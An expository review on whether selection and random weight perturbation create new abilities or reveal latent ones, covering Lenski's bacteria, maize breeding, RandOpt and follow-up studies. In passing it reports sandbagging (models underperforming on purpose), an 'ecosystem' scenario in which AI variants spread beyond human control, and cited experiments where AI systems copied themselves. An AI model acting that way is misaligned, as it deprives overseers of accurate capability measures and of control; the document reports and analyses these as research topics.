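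The instruction set could express EQU from the start, but this doesn't mean that EQU was "already there" in any useful sense. By that standard, all of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions were already there too. The same problem arises if every possible output of a language model counts as already there.

### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Lenski also started an experiment in 1988 with real bacteria and no built-in rewards for intermediate steps. He founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. They live in flasks with limited glucose and plenty of citrate, which this species normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Most of what followed was steady improvement. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, and that the fitness of any two populations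 usually differs by only a few percent. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on citrate.

Citrate use could have come from a single very rare mutation that might have struck any population at any time, or the population's earlier history might have made it possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving frozen samples from many points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Citrate use evolved again in some replays, but only in bacteria from about generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor never produced it, even when the researchers screened trillions of cells. So something in the first 20,000 generations had raised the odds of citrate use evolving.

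Later genetic work divided the process into three stages. The first, potentiation, made citrate use possible or worthwhile. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes research tracing potentiation to bacteria that had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. That adaptation changed their metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial.

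The ability appeared in the second stage. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but they did not switch it on when oxygen was present. A mutation then placed a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The resulting bacteria grew only weakly on citrate and could easily have died out. They survived partly because they appeared late, when mutations with large benefits had become rare and competition from other improved bacteria had eased. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) likewise conclude in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the innovation depended on the population keeping its potential to evolve citrate use until competition eased.

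In the third stage, refinement, further mutations produced bacteria that used citrate much better, and by generation 33,000 the population had grown several-fold. Measuring only growth on citrate would have shown no growth for 31,000 generations and then a sharp increase within the next 2,000.

The ability to grow on citrate in oxygen was new by any practical test, since the ancestor lacked it and trillions of attempts did not produce a descendant that had it. Supporters of the amplification view can fairly point out that the most important component, the transport gene, was there from the start. The main mutation put that gene to work in a new setting. Much the same could happen in a trained model, where a useful component may already exist but operate only in certain contexts.

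The long wait also depended on what the experiment rewarded. In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported that when citrate was the main opportunity for growth, *E. coli* evolved to use it in as few as 12 generations and usually within about 100. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria could prosper by getting better at using glucose, and eleven of the twelve populations have done only that. Lenski's experiment shows that selection can lead to a sudden new ability, but also how easily a population can improve for decades without gaining one.

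### Beyond the starting range

A breeding experiment on maize shows how far selection can change a population without relying on any particular new mutation. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, measured the oil in 163 ears of one variety. They averaged about 4.7% oil, and the oiliest ear had about 6%. He and his successors kept planting seed from the oiliest ears, and after a century the line averaged about 20%. A similar line selected for protein went from about 11% to about 30%.

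The spread among those first ears suggests a standard deviation of no more than about half a percentage point. The oil line therefore moved at least 30 standard deviations, whereas the best of ten billion draws from a bell curve would be only about 6.4 above the mean. Repeated selection can clearly go further than a single pick from the starting population.

Most of the necessary gene versions were probably present in 1896, scattered across different plants. When geneticists later crossed high-oil and low-oil lines, they traced the difference in oil content to about 50 regions of the genome, each with a small effect. If a plant carries two copies of each of 50 genes, and each gene has two equally common versions, the chance that all 100 copies are the favourable version is about 1 in 10³⁰. Such a plant almost certainly wouldn't appear in any field by chance, but generations of selection and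 crossing can bring the favourable versions together. Merging models might do something similar if the models have different useful changes that still work when combined.

All the maize contained some oil at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether selection can produce new kinds of ability. It does show that selection can combine parts already present in a population into a whole that was not.

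### Why long plateaus can end abruptly

Of the 111 changes leading to EQU, 48 made no difference to fitness. Such neutral changes help explain why evolving populations can go a long time without improving and then improve suddenly. If every step raised the score, progress would look fairly smooth on a good enough test.

Many different genomes can produce the same behaviour. If a series of single neutral mutations connects them, a population can drift from one to another while its fitness stays flat. Each genome along the way has a different set of neighbours, meaning the genomes one mutation away. The population may therefore reach a genome with a much fitter neighbour, even though its starting genome had none. In the 1990s, Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster observed this in simulated RNA molecules selected for folding into a target shape. Fitness stayed level for long periods while the sequences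 kept changing, then rose abruptly.

Some plateaus happen simply by chance. If each generation has a 1% chance of producing the next improvement, the average wait is 100 generations, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 produce no improvement. Even then, the expected wait is still another 100. A developer therefore cannot tell from the length of a plateau alone whether the search has run out of possibilities.

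How a developer selects variants affects how much neutral variation survives. In the earlier example, 1,000 separate lines collected five harmless changes in about 270 generations. If the developer instead breaks ties by choosing one variant at random and copying it 1,000 times, the other 999 lines vanish each generation with their changes, and the typical wait rises to about 1,100 generations. *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter on evolving neural networks, similarly criticizes engineers' usual practice of using small populations and strong selection, which finds good solutions quickly but discards variation that might have been useful later. Natural populations, by contrast, are often large, with weak selection and plenty of genetic redundancy.

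The chapter also explains how a small genetic change can have a large effect. Suppose a program outputs all ones if two switches, a and b, are both on, and all zeros otherwise. One parent has only a on and the other has only b on, so both output zeros. If a child takes each switch from a randomly chosen parent, it has a one in four chance of having both on and outputting all ones. The chapter calls such leaps "miracle jumps". They are impossible if the genome lists the output bits directly, because neither parent has any ones to pass on. Neural networks can support them, since changing a few weights can alter many outputs at once, but beneficial jumps are not necessarily common.

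### Searching without a target

Some researchers conclude that scoring variants by their progress towards a goal is often a mistake, because the most useful intermediate steps may not resemble the goal. Adapting to acetate, for example, did not look like progress towards eating citrate. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested an alternative called novelty search, which rewards a variant for behaving differently from earlier ones. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit produced a solution in 3 of 40 runs, while rewarding novelty produced one in 39.

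Novelty search is part of the wider field of open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and more complex things without a fixed goal. O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* presents life on Earth as the main evidence that this is possible, because evolution has kept producing new things for several billion years, whereas a typical machine-learning run ends once it has a solution. The example proves that repeated selection can build extraordinary abilities from very simple beginnings. But evolution involved an enormous number of organisms over that time, so the example doesn't show how much a developer could achieve in a few hundred rounds.

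A maze also has a limited number of places to go, so a search for new behaviour will eventually reach the exit. In a larger space, most new behaviours are useless. But the maze result still shows that a selection loop can fail because of its scoring, even when its variants are capable of succeeding.

Repeated extinctions may also help selection build new abilities. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes an experiment in which simulated organisms spread across a grid by mutating their positions. They also inherited a mutation rate, which could itself mutate. Without interruptions, they gradually filled the grid. When the researchers repeatedly killed all but five at random, the populations ended up about 50% more evolvable, measured by how readily they changed position. Lines that spread quickly into empty space left more descendants, so they were more likely to survive the next extinction.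 In a second experiment, with simulated two-legged walkers, populations that went through extinctions eventually showed a wider range of behaviour than those that did not.

### Perhaps the supply of variation decides

A third view holds that both sides pay too much attention to selection, and that whether a population suddenly gains a new ability depends mainly on what its mutations can produce. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries ended a 1905 book on mutation with a remark he credited to a critic, that selection may explain the survival of the fittest but cannot explain their arrival. On this view, the same selection rule might refine existing abilities when mutations only adjust familiar behaviour, and lead to new ones when mutations produce something different.

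In *Arrival of the Fittest* (2014), the biologist Andreas Wagner tried to explain where new forms come from. His work on proteins, RNA and metabolism suggests that networks of neutral changes extend so far that two genomes can do the same thing while sharing little of their sequence. Different new forms are within reach from different places on such a network, so a population spread along it can reach many more of them than one clustered at a single point. In this account, new forms come largely from the way genomes map to behaviour, and selection mainly keeps the population viable while it explores.

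The supply of variation can evolve. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, describe how the evolution of development changes the distribution of forms that mutation produces. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* gives a simple demonstration in which a population evolved to match a series of symmetrical bit strings, with the target changing at intervals. The genomes contained links between positions that influenced which bits mutated together. Over time the population evolved links that favoured symmetrical changes, and it found each new target faster. Although selection was based only on success with past targets, it also improved the mutations available for future ones.

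Lenski's bacteria suggest that the kind of variation matters more than the amount. Half of the twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates, but *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that their fitness improved only slightly faster as a result. A developer who doubles the random noise added to a model's weights may likewise gain little if most of the changes are of the same unhelpful kind.

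When AI systems design their successors, they produce the variation that selection acts on. Harris shows that in his model, a line's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the long-run geometric average of its descendants' growth across generations. A system that scores well now can lose to a weaker one that designs better successors. A developer who selects only on current scores may therefore discard the most promising line, much as strict selection would have discarded the damaged ancestors of EQU.

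The main difficulty with the variation-first view is that selection also affects which variations turn up. Philosophers have argued about this for decades. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why any particular child does. He argued that natural selection likewise explains the make-up of a population but not why an individual has its traits, which is explained by its parents, genes and development.

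Karen Neander replied that the comparison fails for cumulative selection. Natural selection affects which organisms will exist later, whereas the classroom rule has no effect on which children will be born. In the five-step example, if one variant in 1,000 has the first four changes and each variant leaves one copy, the chance that the next generation includes the finished ability is about 1 in 1,000. If selection has already given all 1,000 variants those four changes, the chance is 63%. Selection raised the chance by producing many more copies with the first four changes, although the fifth mutation was no more likely in any one of them.

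Sober's point still holds for individuals, since even the first variant with the finished ability got its last change from mutation. But Neander seems to have the better argument for a developer who wants to know whether a loop will ever produce a certain ability, because selection can greatly raise the chance that the ability appears in some variant, even if it never directly makes any of the changes.

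### The argument over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied these ideas to AI in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, human control erodes and selection favors whichever variants are good at spreading.

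Their case for rapid gains rests mostly on variation. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, emphasises two advantages over biology. AI systems can pass on what they have learned, while most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. They can also improve by design, without waiting for a useful random change. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds that models could borrow working code from elsewhere, roughly as bacteria pick up antibiotic-resistance genes from other species.

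Earlier experiments with digital evolution also support this case. In Avida, competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions. Each side's improvements created new problems for the other, so nobody had to design the intermediate rewards. In AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary search started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered several core ideas of machine learning. This is good evidence that selection can assemble a method from simple parts, although people already knew the methods it found.

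The boldest suggestion from Müller and colleagues is that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of cells or multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) questions this, noting that ordinary evolution also produces growing complexity and new forms of cooperation on a smaller scale. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still maintain AI systems and that open-ended self-improvement remains confined to controlled settings.

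Most of the criticism has concerned control. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare current AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want. Boudry later argued that the PNAS paper overstated how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding could go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves.

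This dispute matters a great deal for safety, but it does not settle what selection can build. Domestication changed maize enormously, so breeders might still produce large new abilities even if Boudry is right about control. The PNAS paper mainly explains why evolution in AI could be fast. It offers little direct evidence that selecting among variants of a trained model has already produced an ability the model lacked.

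### What the case needs

The first condition is a series of viable intermediate variants. They need not all be improvements, but the selection loop has to keep them long enough for a better variant to develop from them. This is harder when scores are noisy, because a useful step that is too small to detect is effectively neutral. Suppose the noise on a test has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and one of 1,000 otherwise equal variants is truly one point better. The luckiest of the others will typically score about seven points above its true level, so the better variant will almost never get the top score. Even a variant that was seven points better would get it only about half the time.

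The population also needs a continuing supply of new variation that copies can inherit. Evolution strategies (ES) are at a disadvantage because they average changes across variants. If only one variant has found a valuable combination of changes, averaging dilutes it, and the diluted version may not work at all.

Finally, selection needs enough generations. With 30 variants per generation instead of 1,000, the five-step ability would take about 170 generations, even if every step were rewarded and the best variant always won. The smaller population would need fewer variants in total, about 5,000 instead of 8,000, because a large population often finds the same next step several times. But a developer with enough computers can test many variants at once, while generations must run one after another. At one generation a day, a population of 1,000 would develop the ability in about eight days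 if each step raised the score. If the steps were harmless but didn't raise the score, it would take about nine months, and the developer would see no sign of progress for most of that time.

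## Do random changes to a trained model reveal new abilities or old ones?

Every example in the previous section needed many generations. The simplest selection experiment needs only one. Researchers add different random noise to the weights of many copies of a trained model, test the copies, and keep the best. In 2026 two researchers reported that this works surprisingly well, and two other groups then investigated why. Random noise contains no information about a task, so if this method makes a model much better at something, the improvement must come from what the model already had or from what the test selected from the noise.

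### Guessing in the neighbourhood of a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, describe a method they call RandOpt. It starts from a trained language model with weights θ and makes N variants:

θᵢ = θ + σᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each weight in the model, and σᵢ sets the size of the noise (0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 in the main experiments). Every variant answers the same 200 training questions from one task, and RandOpt keeps the K variants with the highest scores. For a new question, each of these K variants gives one answer, and RandOpt returns the most common one. Gan and Isola made 5,000 variants and kept 50 in their main comparison.

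No variant depends on another's results, so with enough computers all the tests can run at once. On 200 processors, the whole procedure took 3.2 minutes for 2,000 variants of a seven-billion-parameter model. With the same total training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, chemistry and story ordering. It achieved almost nothing on an untrained network.

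To explain the difference, Gan and Isola measured how common good variants are. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task and m is a margin. In words, it is the chance that a random perturbation scores at least m above the base model. They measured it on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, none of the 500 variants of the smallest model matched the base model's score, while 64% of the variants of the largest one did. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The density also rose with size when they required a real margin, such as five points. They call the surroundings of a large model a thicket, and those of a small one a haystack with few needles.

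The 64% figure is less striking than it sounds, because about half of all variants would match or beat the base model even if noise left their ability unchanged and only changed which questions they happened to get right. Some of the rise with model size may therefore occur because this amount of noise breaks small models but not large ones. The results that count only variants beating the base model by a margin are better evidence that real improvements are nearby, although luck on a test can also produce a five-point lead.

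Gan and Isola then asked whether the good variants were good at everything. They ranked 500 variants on each of seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

D would be 0 if the same variants ranked highest on every task, and 1 if a variant's rank on one task didn't help predict its rank on another. D rose steadily with model size, and variants that did well on one task often did badly on others. Gan and Isola concluded that the variants are specialists. But luck would also push D towards 1, since a lucky score in chemistry doesn't carry over to mathematics. In small models, noise that breaks the model lowers all its scores together, which would keep D low. So the rise in D is consistent with the variants being specialists, but it could also happen if they weren't.

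A much smaller experiment shows more clearly where the useful variation comes from. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves. Given a stretch of a curve, it predicted the next value, then fed its predictions back in to continue further. The training curves included straight lines, sine waves, square waves, sawtooth waves and a few others, all with random settings. They then made 1,000 noisy variants of the network and had each one continue a particular straight line.

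With no training, small perturbations barely changed the model's predictions, and none of the variants came close to the line. After training on all the curve types, the base model often misidentified the curve type from the short stretch it was given. Its variants predicted many different continuations, and some followed the line well. After training on straight lines alone, the base model was already almost perfect, so perturbing it could hardly improve its predictions.

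Varied training gave the network several ways to continue a curve, and the noise made it favour one or another. This would explain why a thicket needs a well-trained model, and it suggests that the variants draw on what the model has learned. Gan and Isola write that the neighbourhood of the trained weights "already contains task-specific experts". They leave open how far beyond the base model's abilities random guessing could go, and note that their gains seem to level off as models grow and as the number of variants increases.

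### What a jump from 10.8% to 63.6% could mean

Tests of language models often measure more than the ability they are meant to test. When Gan and Isola ran GSM8K, a strict checker accepted a correct final answer only if it came after a particular marker. So they split the improvement into parts for one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to follow instructions.

With 3,000 variants and 50 voters, RandOpt answered 86.7% of the 1,319 test questions correctly. On 19.0% of the questions, the base model had the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. On 12.3%, the base model's answer was wrong and RandOpt's was right. On 0.7%, RandOpt got the answer wrong after the base model had got it right. About three fifths of the gain therefore came from formatting. Formatting also accounted for a large part of the gain from reinforcement learning on the same model, so this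 effect is not specific to random changes.

Gan and Isola compared a vote among 50 variants with a single answer from the base model, so their result can't distinguish a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable. The 12.3% may still be a gain in reasoning, as they call it.

RandOpt's largest gain was with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown. In a typical Countdown problem, the model must write an equation that reaches a target from a few given numbers, using each at most once. The base model solved 10.8% of the problems, and RandOpt raised that to 63.6%, a gain of 52.8 points that is far too large to be luck on a large test set. Two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, ended near 10%, no better than the base model. Evolution strategies (ES), which adjust the weights over many rounds, reached 60.3%.

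Whether the ability is new depends on the base model's coverage, meaning which problems it can solve given enough attempts. Gan and Isola report a pass@50 of 40.0% for the base model. At face value, the base model failed all 50 attempts on 60.0% of the problems, and RandOpt solved at least 39% of those. But a model that answers a problem correctly 1% of the time will fail all 50 attempts more often than not.

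The 40.0% figure may also be too low. If the most common of 50 answers is correct, then at least one of the 50 is correct, so pass@50 can't be lower than the accuracy of a majority vote over the same answers. Yet for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, Gan and Isola report a pass@50 of 19.5% and a majority-vote accuracy of 30.8%. The two numbers must come from different samples or settings, and it is unclear how much of the base model's coverage the 19.5% figure missed.

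Gan and Isola argue that RandOpt's gains don't come from undoing sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse than it could, whether or not anyone intended this. Earlier work had found that noise in the weights can undo sandbagging. But RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data and methods, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, rose from 31.3% to 59.3%. Even if sandbagging is ruled out, the ability could still have been latent in the base model rather than new.

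### The same gains from a frozen model

If useful experts sit close to the trained weights, RandOpt's gains should depend on changing those weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested this by removing more and more of the weight change. They first reran RandOpt with Gan and Isola's code and got gains of broadly the same size, so the two groups agree that the effect exists.

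On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% without RandOpt and 90.8% with it. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and adding noise to any one block recovered much of the gain. Even noise in a single component of the first block was enough to recover at least 85% of the gain, whichever component was chosen, and some components recovered all of it. The improvement therefore doesn't need a coordinated change across the network.

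Next they left every weight alone. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the simplest way to write an answer is to take the token with the highest score each time. For each variant, Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score:

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ

Each variant kept its own set of random numbers fixed at every step and for every question. One variant might use "so" instead of "therefore" slightly more often throughout, and another might end sentences less often. Each token becomes e^(σε) times as likely as before, relative to the others, where ε is the token's random number. With σ = 2, the value used for OLMo, a token whose random number is one standard deviation above average becomes about seven times as likely. Selection and voting worked exactly as in RandOpt. The paper calls the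 general procedure perturb-select-vote.

A fixed list of token preferences is the same for every question, so it can't contain a method for solving arithmetic puzzles. The frozen model still does all the computation that depends on the question. If variants that differ only in these lists do as well as RandOpt's, then the frozen model already had the ability to solve the problems.

The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in per cent. Every vote uses 50 voters. Dufour and colleagues drew 5,000 variants for weight noise but only 1,000 for the output bias. The ordinary samples come from the unchanged model at a temperature of 0.7, so it can choose tokens other than the most probable one. For the last column, the researchers averaged weights into a single model instead of voting.

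| Task | Base model | Weight noise and vote | Output bias and vote | Ordinary samples and vote | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
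| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

The output bias matched or beat weight noise on five of the seven tasks, with a fifth as many variants. Its success in chemistry is only partly evidence of skill, because it did well by naming the most common type of reaction more often.

In a stricter comparison, Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's own prompts, data and scoring, with 5,000 variants of each kind. They tested four models on seven tasks and could not statistically distinguish the two methods on 22 of the 28 model-task pairs. The output bias was significantly better on three pairs, all in mathematics, and significantly worse on three, in chemistry and story ordering. A few of the 22 ties are uninformative. On the chemistry task, for instance, both methods scored exactly 31.9%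 with all three Qwen models, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. The close match on the mathematics tasks is more persuasive because the gains there were large.

### How a vote turns a rare answer into a reliable one

Ordinary sampling, which involves no perturbation or selection, did slightly better than RandOpt on Countdown. This is perhaps the strongest evidence in the table against the idea that the noise found something new.

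Voting can have this effect because wrong answers tend to differ. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and gives any particular wrong answer at most 5% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but among 50 attempts the right answer should appear about 15 times and each wrong one at most two or three times, so the vote will almost always be correct. If many problems are like this, accuracy can jump with no change in the model's knowledge. If the most common answer is wrong, voting will produce that wrong answer more consistently than single attempts do.

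Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is the closest available comparison with the Llama result, since it started from a similarly low score on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues found that weight noise raised its score from 13.7% to 53.5%. The output bias raised it to 57.1%, and a vote over ordinary samples from the unchanged model raised it to 56.1%. There seems to be little doubt that the noise amplified an existing ability in this case.

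Gan and Isola also reported only 12.8% from voting over ordinary samples from this model. A different sampling temperature could explain a gap like this, since voting helps little when the 50 answers are nearly identical. For the Llama model they reported 25.6% from ordinary voting, which would be the best reason to think that RandOpt did something more. But if their version of voting did so poorly on one model, it may have done poorly on Llama too. Dufour and colleagues tested no language model above seven billion parameters, so they did not rerun the Llama case. This jump, too, was probably mostly an old ability becoming reliable, but the experiment that would settle the question is missing.

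Selection still matters for weaker models. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 24.9% with ordinary samples and a vote, 33.2% with weight noise, and 40.4% with the output bias. When most of a model's answers are poor, removing the worst variants before the vote helps, but only if a variant's quality lasts from one question to the next. Ordinary sampling uses fresh randomness for every token, so a sample's success on the selection questions doesn't predict its success on later ones. Dufour and colleagues prove that ranking such samples can't change the result of the vote. A fixed perturbation persists across questions, so it is a simple case of heritable variation.

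Individual variants of the stronger OLMo model had little of value to pass on. The best single variant on Countdown beat the base model by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on questions not used for selection. Even if all 5,000 variants were equally good, the luckiest could lead by about 11 points on a 200-question test. On another set of unused questions, the variants that RandOpt selected averaged 69.7%, while randomly chosen variants averaged 69.4% and the base model scored 67.7%. Nearly all of the gain to 91.7% must therefore have come from the vote among the 50 selected variants, so a "jump" of this kind belongs to the group rather than to any single variant.

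Gan and Isola transferred most of the gain to a single model by fine-tuning the original model on the answers of the 50 selected variants. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the vote's 76.4%. Later variants can therefore inherit the gain, but this method requires some ordinary gradient training.

Averaging the weights, by contrast, gained almost nothing. Dufour and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected variants don't form a cluster of related experts. They also found that the directions of the selected perturbations were as unrelated as random ones, which largely explains why averaging gained so little. The average of 50 unrelated noise vectors is only about a seventh as long as any one of them, so the averaged model ends up almost back at the base model. This would probably happen even if each variant were a real expert for its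 own separate reason.

### What the frozen model leaves open

Dufour and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why noise anywhere in the network acts like noise on the output. For a small perturbation, the new scores are approximately

ℓ(x; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + σJ(x)ε

where J(x) is the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each score for input x. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's top choice of token. At 0.002 it predicted about 76%, and at 0.006 only 25%.

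The argument is weaker than the experiment with the frozen model. Any small enough change to a network acts approximately like this, including those from gradient training, and J(x) differs from one question to another, so the formula alone can't show that a change is superficial. The approximation is also poor for larger noise, and Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005. The reply therefore explains RandOpt's gains better than it explains why good variants become more common as models grow.

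An experiment with images provides some independent support. Dufour and colleagues added noise to the weights of DINOv3, a large image model, and fitted a new simple classifier to each variant. If the noise had produced more useful visual features, the new classifiers should have been more accurate. On two datasets where the test images differed from the training images, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose by one point at most. Adding random biases to the scores for each class raised it by five or six points, mostly by correcting how often the classifier chose each class.

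They say their findings don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights. Weight noise may have effects in larger models that an output bias can't copy, and more organised searches of the same neighbourhood may find things that random noise misses. They also tried applying both kinds of noise at once. If weight noise reached abilities that an output bias can't, the combination should have done better than either alone, but it did no better than the stronger method on nine of twelve model-task pairs.

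### One push for every question

A third group, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), asked in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* what ordinary fine-tuning adds to a model. They used 18 language models, with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, and 26 benchmarks. Seventeen were standard tasks, such as answering science questions or sorting articles by topic. The other nine were behaviours, such as replying in French or repeating the last word of the input.

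They began with LoRA, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction ΔW to each weight matrix. If z(x) is the list of numbers that reaches a matrix for input x, and μ is its average over many inputs, then what LoRA adds splits into two parts:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

Only the second part changes with the input. If fine-tuning had taught the model a new method for solving problems, the second part should account for much of fine-tuning's effect, because a method has to take the particular problem into account.

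On the standard tasks, either part alone can apparently produce most of LoRA's improvement. The constant part alone kept 85% of it. Removing the constant part still left 61%, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%.

So Gröger and colleagues trained the constant part directly. Their "shift adapter" learns one list of numbers per layer and adds it to the model's internal state at every position, whatever the question. Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, the base models scored 62.0%, the shift adapter 74.6% and LoRA 74.5%. For one of the smaller models, the shift adapter has about 43,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 9.2 million for LoRA. The two methods also tended to solve the same questions. When one method solved a question that the base model got wrong, the other solved it too 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance.

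They describe the base model's expertise as potential and say the shift makes it actual. In this report's terms, the expertise was a latent ability. The evidence fits well with the frozen-model experiments, although Gröger and colleagues used gradients to find the right push, while RandOpt and the output bias rely on chance and selection.

Some of the improvement is probably shallow again. The largest gain was in sorting articles into 14 topics, where the average score rose from 51% to over 98%. A model that knows what an article is about but uses the wrong label would show this pattern. On a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the gain was smaller, from 31% to 42%. Most standard tasks can't be used to determine how much a model already knew, because nobody knows everything it learned from its training text.

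### Rules that the base model could not know

Two of the nine behaviours avoid this problem. In one, the model had to replace the first letter of the input according to an arbitrary cipher. In the other, it had to answer with a word that an arbitrary table assigned to the input's first letter. Gröger and colleagues made up both rules, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. If it gets them right, fine-tuning must have added something. These two mappings are the most informative of the 26 benchmarks because they are the only ones that a base model certainly hasn't learned.

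The constant part of LoRA did worse here, keeping 84% of the improvement on the cipher and 64% on the table, or 74% for the two together. It kept 92% on rules that the base model could already follow, such as copying the input. Gröger and colleagues' theory predicts a drop, but 74% is still a lot for something that is supposed to only activate existing knowledge.

Further tests showed that a shift adapter can store new information as well as bring out an existing ability. When trained directly on arbitrary tables, it learned up to about 200 entries. Its success on a task therefore doesn't by itself prove that the base model already had the ability. Performance on examples outside the training data distinguishes the two cases. After training on only 8 of the 26 letters, the adapter correctly answered 28% of questions about those letters but 0.1% of questions about the other 18, so it had memorised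 table entries. After training on 8 examples of a personality or style, it achieved 59% of its full gain on completely new instructions, so it had brought out a style the base model could already produce.

A second experiment, by Gröger and colleagues, marks the boundary more precisely. They made up six rules that each turn a list of nonsense words into one of three answers. One depended on the first letter, others on the number of words, letters or vowels, and one was random. Before fine-tuning, they tested whether a simple linear formula could predict the right answer from the base model's internal state. They did this for four models, giving 24 rule-model pairs.

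The formula worked for the rules based on the first letter and the number of words, and shift adapters learned those rules, scoring between 70% and 100% on new inputs. For the number of letters, the number of vowels and the random rule, neither the formula nor the shift adapters did much better than chance (33%). Across the 24 pairs, no shift adapter learned a rule that the formula could not recover. LoRA, which can change how the model treats each input, did better on vowels. Its largest version reached 55% on one model and 52% on another, compared with 37% and 36% for the shift adapter. Training can therefore add a little of what a base model lacks, but apparently not through a constant shift.

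The same test also fails early in a model's training, as it should if the ability isn't there yet. After OLMo-2-7B had been trained on nine billion tokens, LoRA could get it to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a shift adapter managed only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41. In between, writing in these scripts had changed from something fine-tuning had to build into something the shift adapter could bring out. This is probably the best evidence in the three papers that "already there" describes a real property of a model and isn't just a phrase that fits any result.

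Gröger and colleagues also repeated Gan and Isola's random search. They drew 300 noisy variants at each of several noise levels, kept the best 20, and rescored those on 64 new questions. They counted a variant as an expert only if it still wrote fluently and beat the base model by at least ten points on the new questions. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the rescored variants qualified. For the nine behaviours, they first measured how far they could scale or rotate a trained shift before it lost half its effect. Random search never found an expert in the quarter of cases where the shift tolerated the least change, and found one 17% of the time in the quarter where it tolerated the most. Random noise seems to find an ability when a wide range of shifts would produce it.

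They scored the variants one at a time, but a vote could in principle do more. Suppose a table assigns one of seven answers to each of 26 letters, and every noisy variant answers according to its own random table. An average variant would get fewer than four letters right. The best of 5,000 would get about 11, and the top 50 would average about nine. On any one letter, about 17 of those 50 should give the right answer and only five or six should give each wrong one, so their vote would get about 25 of the 26 letters right. One round of selection followed by a vote would produce a table that no variant had and that the base model could not have learned.

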